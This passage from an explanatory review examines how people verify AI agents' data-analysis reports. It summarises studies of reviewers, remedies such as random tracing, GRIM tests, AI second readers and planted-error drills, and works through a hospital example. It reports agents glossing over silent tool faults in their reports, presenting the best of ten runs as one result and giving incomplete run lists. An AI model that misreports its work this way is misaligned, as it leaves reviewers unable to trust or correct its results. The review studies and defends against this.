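Agents may also filter out the errors that would have looked odd to a reviewer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how well agents notice faults in the tools they use. When a fault came without an error message, agents missed it in 41% of trials, and in some of those trials they smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. The detection rate was 32 points lower than for faults with a message, which implies that agents missed only about 9% of those. If both kinds were equally common, about four in five of the missed faults would be silent, and a reviewer is also less likely to notice silent faults.

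### Biologists checking their own data

The analysts in that study were checking unfamiliar datasets. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) instead observed ten scientists working with their own tissue images, in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*. Each scientist spent about an hour directing Claude Science, Anthropic's research agent, through tasks such as segmentation, which means marking each cell's boundary.

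All ten scientists looked at images to assess the agent's work and said that an explanation and code wouldn't be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see. The researchers classified 201 inspections by how closely the scientists had looked. Just over half (104) were brief glances, 75 were deliberate inspections, such as zooming in or comparing two images, and 22 were returns to a result the scientist had already examined.

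Inspecting the agent's output properly often took effort. None of its charts and images in these sessions was interactive, so four scientists opened the data in their usual image viewer. One asked the agent to write a script to open the viewer, and got a working view 24 minutes after the script first failed. In the checking model, this is a large increase in c caused by the output's format. Eight of the ten scientists also had trouble following what the agent was doing while it worked.

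A record of people checking the agent's work doesn't show that they ended up distrusting it, because some checks found that the work was good. One scientist suspected that the agent had done a bad job of removing an image's background, compared the output with the raw image and with their own earlier version, and concluded, "Sorry, my mistake. It's actually good."

The scientists who inspected results more closely expected agents to be less helpful in their work (a rank correlation of −0.83). With ten people, each working on a different dataset, the study can't show whether scepticism led to closer inspection or resulted from it. Hugie and colleagues also didn't audit the analyses, so nobody knows how many errors the scientists missed when they only glanced at the results.

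### Researchers who run AI-written code

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed a larger sample, from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Each respondent described one recent task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. The table shows how often some of these checks appeared in the 506 usable accounts, and one account could include several.

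| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Respondents described their checks from memory and may have left out those they considered too obvious to mention. Most used ChatGPT, and the survey predates the agents of late 2026, which run their own code.

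Running an agent's code shows whether it crashes, but most agent failures are of other kinds. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audited 800 attempts at research tasks and recorded 12,712 failures, of which only 7.9% were engineering failures. Most of the rest concerned unfaithful reporting, scientific integrity or shallow analysis, which can all occur in code that runs without errors. Agents have usually fixed the crashes before a person sees the result, so a reviewer who reruns the code and gets the same number has mostly repeated a check the agent already did.

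A few respondents used stronger checks. One created two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on them. This can reveal a mistake in the calculation even if the code runs without an error message and its output on the real data looks plausible.

People checked charts less rigorously. Of the 100 people who had used AI to make or edit a chart, 56 said they judged it by looking at it. One explained that "it's entirely about the visualization so it's literally visually validated". Looking at the finished chart is a reasonable way to check a change to the colour of the bars, but it can't show whether the bars contain the right data.

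People's confidence that they could evaluate the output was almost unrelated to how many kinds of check they reported (r = 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (r = 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (r = 0.30). A manager who asks a colleague "are you sure this is right?" may therefore learn more about the colleague's general confidence than about what they checked.

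### Fact-checkers who ignored broken charts

Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, studied how 22 people fact-checked an article about the film industry. Participants had the underlying data on 1,724 films and a browser extension with four tools. One gave an automatic verdict with a written explanation and a chart, and another was a chatbot. The other two, a searchable table and a chart builder, didn't use AI.

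Participants often trusted the automatic tool's written conclusion and ignored its charts, which were frequently broken or wrongly scaled. This is an impression from interviews and recordings, as the researchers don't give a count. Ignoring the charts may have been sensible, because a chart can display badly even when the calculation is correct. But the tool produced the conclusion and the chart in the same process, so a broken chart was also a reason to inspect the calculation. Inconsistent numbers bothered people more. One participant got different correlations from the automatic tool and the chatbot and asked, "why are the numbers not consistent?"

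These participants checked more actively than the chart novices who rarely verified what ChatGPT drew for them. Participants built their own chart 55 times after seeing the tool's conclusion, and ten of the 22 tended to treat such a chart as decisive.

The researchers had planted six claims in the article and could compare the tool's and the participant's verdicts with the right answer in 79 cases.

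| Type of claim | Cases | Tool was right | Participant was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle with the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Participants were right in 76% of cases overall but failed to recognise about half of the misleading claims. Their confidence averaged 6.35 out of 7 across all verdicts. Since everyone had access to the AI, the study can't show whether they would have made the same mistakes without it.

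Most errors on misleading claims came from one claim. The article correctly reported that dramas had the highest average rating, then concluded that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. A participant who charted ratings by genre would have confirmed the statistic, and may have thought this confirmed the conclusion too. Someone who traces the hospital's 91.4% to the log could make the same mistake.

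### When reviewers see only the output

Reviewers cannot diagnose some errors by looking only at the finished result. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, asked a coding agent to build a 3D scene containing a house, a few trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator who saw pictures of each scene, but not the code, told the agent what was wrong. The agent never produced a fully successful scene in three groups of ten runs with increasingly detailed instructions.

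One sequence of three runs shows why the feedback didn't help.

1. The agent's code checked whether each new object would collide with anything already in the scene, including the ground. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time. The evaluator saw a scene with objects missing and said so.
2. The agent rewrote the code, and the trees and cars appeared. But the new version left the house out of the collision check, so objects overlapped. The evaluator reported the overlap.
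3. The agent put everything back into the collision check, including the ground, and the objects went missing again.

The evaluator's comments were accurate each time, but missing objects can have many causes, and the picture didn't show which. When Wang and Wang added an instruction to leave the ground out of the check, the agent succeeded within three rounds in all three tests.

That instruction revealed the answer, so the tests show that the agent lacked this information. They don't show that a reviewer with access to the code would have found it. The study also had only one evaluator and one task, and used only Claude models.

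A reviewer of data analyses has a harder job than Wang and Wang's evaluator, who could at least see that something was wrong. A 91.4% from an unfair comparison looks the same as a 91.4% from a fair one, so the hospital's reviewer couldn't tell which one she has even after an hour of careful reading.

In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues describe the 3D experiment and add that the record of a review can be as uninformative as the output. If an organisation records only "approved" or "rejected", nobody can later tell whether the reviewer examined the result.

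### How many errors peer reviewers find

People missed errors in each other's analyses long before they had AI-generated ones to check. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned, on average, two of the eight.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine planted major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Those who recommended rejection found more than those who didn't. Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, because someone who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the others.

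Peer reviewers usually see a manuscript without the data or code, so they too judge only the output. The reviewer of an agent's report can do better if she has the logs and time to read them. But she may know little about the methods the agent used, whereas the *BMJ*'s reviewers were experts in medical research.

A low detection rate in a study of AI output therefore doesn't show that AI has made reviewers careless. To show that, researchers would have to give people the same flawed analyses and tell some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. None of the studies of analysts, biologists, programmers and fact-checkers included that comparison. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some data scientists trusted a colleague's analysis and were inclined to skip auditing the code, so reviewers might not check an analysis more carefully when they think a person wrote it. Reviewers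 already missed errors before AI, but AI can make the problem worse by producing more analyses than the same reviewers can read.

### Knowing the subject and being good with numbers

Knowledge of the subject helps people notice implausible results. One analyst rejected a list of top Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*. Another thought 2,800 incoming flights "felt like a lot" for one day and went back to the AI's procedure. The AI had counted each booking row as a separate flight.

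Two of the biologists made judgements that didn't require reading any code. One knew that an antibody had run out during an experiment, and so could confirm that the agent was right to flag one image channel as faulty. The other rated their comfort with coding at 1 out of 5 but knew which further markers they needed to see before judging a segmentation.

Experts can also use their knowledge to explain away a wrong result. In one session, the agent chose an unsuitable segmentation method and flagged some unusually large cells. The biologist decided they were "just big cells" and said that size depends on the tissue. After the session, the same biologist named large cells as a reason to question a result.

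Technical skill helps with different errors. Analysts who didn't know Python could often follow the AI's steps if they knew another language for handling data, while those who couldn't follow the code were less sure of their verdicts. But in the survey of researchers, more experienced programmers were more confident that they could evaluate AI output, yet didn't report more checks or noticeably different ones. Being comfortable with numbers may even make people worse at reviewing, since those who felt more at ease with numbers were more swayed by whichever attribute was expressed as a number.

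Suppose the hospital's agent tested the new model on unusually easy appointments, of which patients missed only 6%. If the report included that figure, a clinic manager who knows that patients normally miss 14% would find it odd. An engineer might confirm that the code calculates accuracy correctly and see nothing wrong, but would be more likely than the manager to notice that the program had loaded a different file for each model.

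### Trust that people report and checking that researchers see

In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers, spent about 15 minutes using an AI system for writing literature reviews. The system paused at certain points until the user approved its work. Afterwards, participants rated how much they would trust its summaries without additional human checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5, and 35% gave a 4 or 5.

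The study didn't measure checking, so this doesn't mean that a third of users don't check. The ratings also followed a short trial with no real review at stake.

The studies differ in how close they came to observing a check, and in whether the researchers knew the right answer.

| Study | Evidence about checking | Did the researchers know which results were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Screen recordings and thinking aloud | Yes |
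| Hugie and colleagues | Screen recordings and thinking aloud | No |
| Thinh and colleagues | Logs of every action, with recordings | For the six planted claims |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Written recollections of one task | No |
| Islam and colleagues | Ratings of trust | No |

Even people who value checking may not do much of it. In a questionnaire, the ten biologists each rated the need for inspection at the ten stages of an analysis, and they called it essential in 75 of the 100 ratings. Yet about half of the inspections in their sessions were glances. A glance may be enough for an expert looking at a familiar kind of image, so they may still have met their own standard. But an organisation that relied on the questionnaire would probably overestimate how closely its reports were checked.

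## Ways to make reviewers of agent reports check more and catch more

A reviewer checks a report when p × d × L is greater than c. A remedy can therefore correct her estimate of the error rate (p), make a check more likely to find an error (d), or reduce the effort of checking (c). An employer can also raise L, the loss she avoids by finding an error, for instance by paying a bonus for careful work. Researchers have tested hardly any of these remedies on people reviewing agent reports, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

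### Judging before seeing the AI's conclusion

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a quick judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour.

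A simulated AI suggested ingredient swaps, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI overlooked the main ingredient, so its figures were for replacing the wrong food. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to give an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button first. Those who answered first could then revise their answer. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

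| | No AI | Suggestions shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row is estimated from the other two. Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but people in the forcing group still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, and forcing didn't improve performance overall. If the estimates are right, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. It would then raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, though the 5-point loss could easily be due to chance. Forcing could still be worthwhile at a lower error rate if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

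The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to separate them, so it provides no evidence that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. Forcing helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. But when the AI was wrong, only those who enjoyed it got significantly better at giving the complete answer, which included the best replacement, going from 2% correct to 11%.

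When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the versions they liked and trusted more. An organisation that chose its review software by satisfaction survey might drop the version that helps reviewers catch the most errors.

Before opening a report, a reviewer can decide what result would persuade her, even though she usually can't work out the agent's result herself. The hospital's reviewer could write down that she will switch models for a gain of at least 2 points, measured on the same appointments. That takes five minutes and gives her a starting point other than "91.4%". It may also raise d, because she will already have thought about what a fair comparison requires. This is an inference from laboratory experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on agent reports.

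### Questions about the agent's plan

Agents often write a plan before they start, and a reviewer can question it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including their flaws.

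Before giving a final judgement, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Combining the two exercises didn't help further and may have been worse. But participants rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a review procedure by how useful people say it is.

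Uneven dropout weakens the result somewhat. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with questions about assumptions. At least 14 people, or about a quarter, must have left the group with questions. If they were less careful than those who stayed, the questions would look more effective than they were. But 59 people finished in the group that did both exercises, so the extra work doesn't obviously explain the dropouts.

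For the hospital's agent, one step of the plan might be "compare the accuracy of the two models". A question about what this step assumes would lead the reviewer to ask whether both models were tested on the same appointments, which she couldn't tell from the finished report. In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the questions about assumptions, so they take little effort to produce. But an agent that has overlooked an assumption may also leave it out of its questions, so it would be safer to have a person or a different model write them. The experiment covered writing tasks, so its result may not apply to data analysis.

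### Changing the format of the report

An organisation can easily require agents to follow a report template. Several sensible rules for the template follow from laboratory findings, but nobody seems to have tested any on reviewers of agent reports.

| Rule | What it should change | What it rests on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put caveats in the same form and units as results | The weight a reviewer gives each caveat | Choices between job candidates and between hotels | The agent has to produce another number, which may be wrong |
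| Round to the digits the data support | False confidence in small differences | Experiments on anchors, recall and arithmetic | Rounded values are harder to trace |
| List every run, with the average and the spread | d, for results picked from several runs | Arithmetic, and agents' own transcripts | The agent may leave runs out |
| Give the file and line behind each number | c | Experiments on the effort of checking | The reference may be wrong |

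A caveat should give the source of any number in it. An agent that is told to quantify leakage but can't search the training data may invent a figure. It can instead report how much leakage would explain the whole gain.

The agent can keep a rounded figure traceable by giving the count as well, as in "417 of 500 correct (83%, ±3 points)".

A list of runs lets reviewers see when an agent has reported only the best of ten, which they can't tell from the score alone. But an agent's own list can be incomplete, as Claude Fable 5's list of 41 runs was. It would be safer for the computer system to record every run where the agent can't edit the record.

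The fourth rule could save the most time. If a reference cuts the time to trace a number from three minutes to 30 seconds, the reviewer can trace 40 figures in 20 minutes instead of two hours. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check, so making output easier to check should lead reviewers to check more. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a proposal by Yin and colleagues (2026) to have agents record the evidence for each claim as they work. A program could then compare a paper's numbers with the logs, but Yin and colleagues didn't build one.

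### Arithmetic that needs only the report

The numbers in a report sometimes contradict each other, and a reviewer can check for this without the agent's files. Psychologists developed two such checks for published papers, where the underlying data are often unavailable.

The first is statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from the reported test statistics to check that the two are consistent. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose the hospital's agent writes that the new model is significantly better, with z = 1.80 and p = 0.036. The usual two-sided p-value for that z is 0.072, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The agent has reported a one-sided value, which counts only differences in the new model's favour. That might be legitimate if the agent planned a one-sided test, so the reviewer should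 check this before rejecting the result.

According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on about a quarter of a million p-values from human-written papers. Around half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match the reported test statistic.

The other is the GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017. It checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. If n people each give a whole-number rating, their total is a whole number k, so the mean m must satisfy

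m = k / n, after rounding

Suppose an agent reports that 25 users gave a chatbot an average rating of 3.47 out of 5. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 whole-number ratings can average 3.47.

The same logic applies to a model's accuracy on a set of questions. On 500 questions, 417 correct answers give 83.40% and 418 give 83.60%, so a score of 83.42% isn't possible.

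The test works best with small samples and many digits. The table shows the chance that the test would detect a percentage with randomly invented digits.

| Items in the test | One decimal place | Two decimal places |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | More than 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 50% |

With 1,000 items or more, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so passing the test means nothing.

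An agent can report an impossible number without having invented it, since it may have dropped some items or averaged several runs. Either is worth knowing about, because the report should have mentioned it.

These tests take almost no effort, since a program can run them on every report, but they find only numbers that contradict other numbers in the report. A score from the wrong model, tested on the same items, will always pass. A score from the wrong dataset can fail only if that dataset has a different number of items. For example, 4,390 correct out of 4,800 training appointments is 91.46%, which is impossible on a test set of 1,200. A score picked as the best of ten runs will pass, and so will a comparison on easier appointments. Since misattributed numbers seem to be common in agents' papers, passing these tests should hardly change the reviewer's estimate of p.

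### Tracing a random sample

Tracing finds many of the errors that arithmetic misses, but tracing every number in a long report takes hours. A reviewer can trace a random sample instead. If a share e of the claims is wrong and she traces n of them, the chance that she meets at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 10% of the claims are wrong, tracing 22 gives a chance of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%.

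| Share of claims that are wrong | Claims to trace for a 90% chance | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114 | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| 5% | 45 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 10% | 22 | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 33 minutes |
| 34% | 6 | 18 minutes |

The last row uses the share of unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated for agent papers in the final test of their checker. If an organisation's reports have as high a share, a reviewer will probably find out in 20 minutes.

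The formula assumes that the report has many more claims than she traces. In a short report she needs a smaller sample, because the claims she traces are a larger share of the total. If 4 of 40 figures are wrong, tracing 17 is enough. The formula also assumes that she recognises every wrong claim she traces. If she recognises only 80% of them, she needs to trace 28 claims instead of 22 at an error rate of 10%.

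The reviewer has to choose the claims she checks at random from the whole report. If she picks the ones that look odd, she will tend to miss misattributed numbers, because they rarely look odd.

The sample is evidence about the claims she hasn't traced, so if she finds an error in it, she should ask the agent for sources for all the rest or trace more herself. If all 22 sampled claims are right, she can be about 90% confident that fewer than 10% of the report's claims are wrong. A report with 100 claims could still contain several errors.

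The reviewer should always trace the headline claims as well as a random sample. A random sample of 22 figures from 100 has only a 22% chance of including any particular figure, and her decision may depend on just one or two. An error in a headline figure can lead her to switch to a worse model, while an error in a minor figure may make no difference. She still needs the random sample because some agents may report headline figures more carefully than the rest.

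The sampling arithmetic is sound, but nobody seems to have tested whether busy reviewers would stick to such a plan or start skipping it after finding no errors in a few reports.

### A second reader that is an AI

An AI reviewer can trace numbers much faster than a person can, which lowers c. Suppose 10 of a report's 100 figures are unsupported. At the rates Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured for a language model, the AI reviewer would flag about 11 figures, 6 of which would be unsupported. The human reviewer could trace those 11 in about half an hour, compared with five hours for all 100. But the AI reviewer would miss the other 4 unsupported figures, so the human reviewer should still trace the headline figures herself.

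The AI reader should probably run on a different model from the agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research by Song (2026) in which a different model could find errors that a reviewer using the same model missed, though the reviewer's capability mattered as much as its independence. They also cite evidence that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it.

The AI reader's output should also be easy to check. If it gives the log line behind each figure, rather than only stating "All figures verified", the human reviewer can check a few of those lines in a minute or two. The way it flags problems matters too. O'Brien and colleagues report that cues marking likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them. But in one study, highlighting words to which the model had assigned a low probability, as some commercial tools do, didn't change behaviour.

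Judging whether an analysis was worth doing or supports its conclusion is a much broader task than tracing a number. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to this. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who said they were strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

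The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

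The benchmark behind these scores measures agreement with people's preferences about proposals, and people often disagree about those. The scores therefore don't show that AI readers are bad at tracing numbers, a task with a right answer in the files. The proposals were also all about AI safety, so the scores may not apply to other kinds of research. For now, it makes sense to have the AI reader trace numbers and the human reviewer decide whether the comparison was fair and what to do about it.

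A second human reader may also help, judging by how Baig and colleagues built their benchmark. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% for strongly confident judgements after it. Baig and colleagues compared researchers from different discussion pairs, so the rise wasn't just partners giving way to each other. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix. However, the rise reflects both discussion and the dropping of less confident judgements, and a second reader roughly doubles the work of a review.

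### Verification features as a sign of care

Features that make checking easier can also make it seem less necessary. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 20 interface designers to identify a problem with Netflix's design, first with ordinary chatbots and then with a prototype that had three verification features. One compared an answer with a company's own data, another searched the web for similar content, and the third showed answers from several AI systems side by side. The prototype also ranked answers by how well they did on the three checks.

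Participants rated each tool on five statements about things like trust and control, with each rating worth 1, 0 or −1 point. The total averaged −0.1 for the ordinary chatbots and 3.65 for the prototype. Some of the increase may come from practice, since everyone tried the prototype second, and from politeness, since the researchers had built it.

Two participants saw the mere presence of the features as a reason for trust. One felt that the ordinary tools didn't care whether the information was true, while the prototype seemed to make an effort to support its answers. The other said the features showed consideration for the reliability of the data.

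The participants used the features, so the study doesn't show that trust rises when nobody does. The researchers also didn't measure accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether the extra trust was deserved. But the two comments make it plausible that a "view source" button beside every number in an agent's report would lower a reviewer's p even if she never clicks it. If she believes her colleagues click it, she may have even less reason to do so.

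To find out whether the button helps, an organisation can record how often reviewers open the sources. If they rarely do, the button has made the reports look better without making them safer. One of the designers suggested making verification compulsory. Reviewers would then have to open the sources, but they might not read them carefully.

### Measuring a review team with planted errors

An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in some reports, as researchers have long done with peer reviewers. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* calls such exercises "reliance drills". Clicks and approval rates show only that people looked and what they decided, not how many errors they missed.

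Suppose a manager plants 20 errors over three months and the team catches 12, or 60%. If the team also found 9 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, and 6 got through. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors anywhere from 11 to 25. The manager would need to plant about 80 errors before introducing a new procedure and 80 after it to tell reliably whether it raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

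The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A misplaced decimal point is easy to plant but may not resemble the errors agents make. Better choices are a score copied from the wrong run, the best of ten runs presented as a single result, or two models tested on different data. The team's catch rate may be very different for each type of error, so the manager should record each rate separately.

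Some of the test reports should contain no errors, because otherwise a team that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Ghosh and colleagues left two of their five tasks free of errors so that they could count people who rejected good output as well as those who accepted bad output.

Planting errors can also improve review directly, because the results can correct a reviewer's estimate of how likely a report is to contain a serious error (p). If audits show that 10% of reports contain one, telling reviewers that figure gives them a reason to check, which a general warning doesn't. This worked for Lijo's AI reviewers, though human reviewers may be less consistent.

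Testing reviewers with planted errors means they spend time on reports that serve no other purpose, and they may resent being tested. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before anybody acts on the report. Telling the team that tests will happen, without saying when, seems fairer than keeping them secret. It will probably also make people more careful, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate at which they would catch errors without the tests.

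### One report, from headline to decision

Suppose the hospital's agent submits a longer version of its report. The main result is that the new model classifies 91.4% of 1,200 test appointments correctly, compared with 87.9% for the old one. The report also contains 40 other figures. The reviewer works through it in this order.

| Step | Minutes | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what would justify switching, before opening the report | 5 | A gain of at least 2 points on the same appointments |
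| Trace the two headline figures to the logs | 10 | Each belongs to the right model and to the test data |
| Compare the appointment numbers in the two files of predictions | 10 | The same 1,200 appointments |
| Look for other training runs | 15 | Ten runs of the new model, which averaged 90.2% |
| Run the arithmetic tests | 5 | No contradictions |
| Trace 17 of the other 40 figures, chosen at random | 51 | One figure is from the training data |

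The steps that could overturn the decision come first, and they are also fairly quick. If she believed only 4% of such reports were wrong, and a wrong one would waste 40 hours, even a perfect check would save her only 96 minutes on average. The full review also takes 96 minutes, so it wouldn't be worth doing. The first four steps take 40 minutes and would be worthwhile if they caught at least 42% of errors. At an error rate of 10%, the full review would be worthwhile if it caught at least 40% of errors.

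The fourth step changes her view of the result. The agent reported the best of ten runs, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 90.2 − 87.9 = 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. That is only just above the 2-point threshold she had written down. If she hadn't written one down, she might have decided afterwards that 2.3 was plenty.

The arithmetic tests don't reassure her much, because with 1,200 appointments every percentage to one decimal place is possible. She learns more from the random sample, which reveals an error. According to the report, the new model identifies 61% of the appointments that patients go on to miss, but the log shows that this is its result on the training data. On the test data it identifies 52%. She asks the agent to correct the figure and to give a source for the 23 figures she hasn't traced. The choice of model doesn't depend on those 23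 figures, so she doesn't wait for their sources.

She still doesn't know whether the gain is large enough, and another hour with the report wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the test itself. So she asks the agent to test both models on last month's 1,400 appointments, which are new to both, and to use the run it had originally picked as the best. The new model gets 1,260 right (90.0%) and the old one 1,226 (87.6%).

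The gain is 2.4 points, close to her corrected estimate. The true gain could still be smaller than 2 points, but two tests have now found a gain above her threshold. She approves the switch and tells the clinic manager to expect the new model to identify about half of missed appointments, not 61%.
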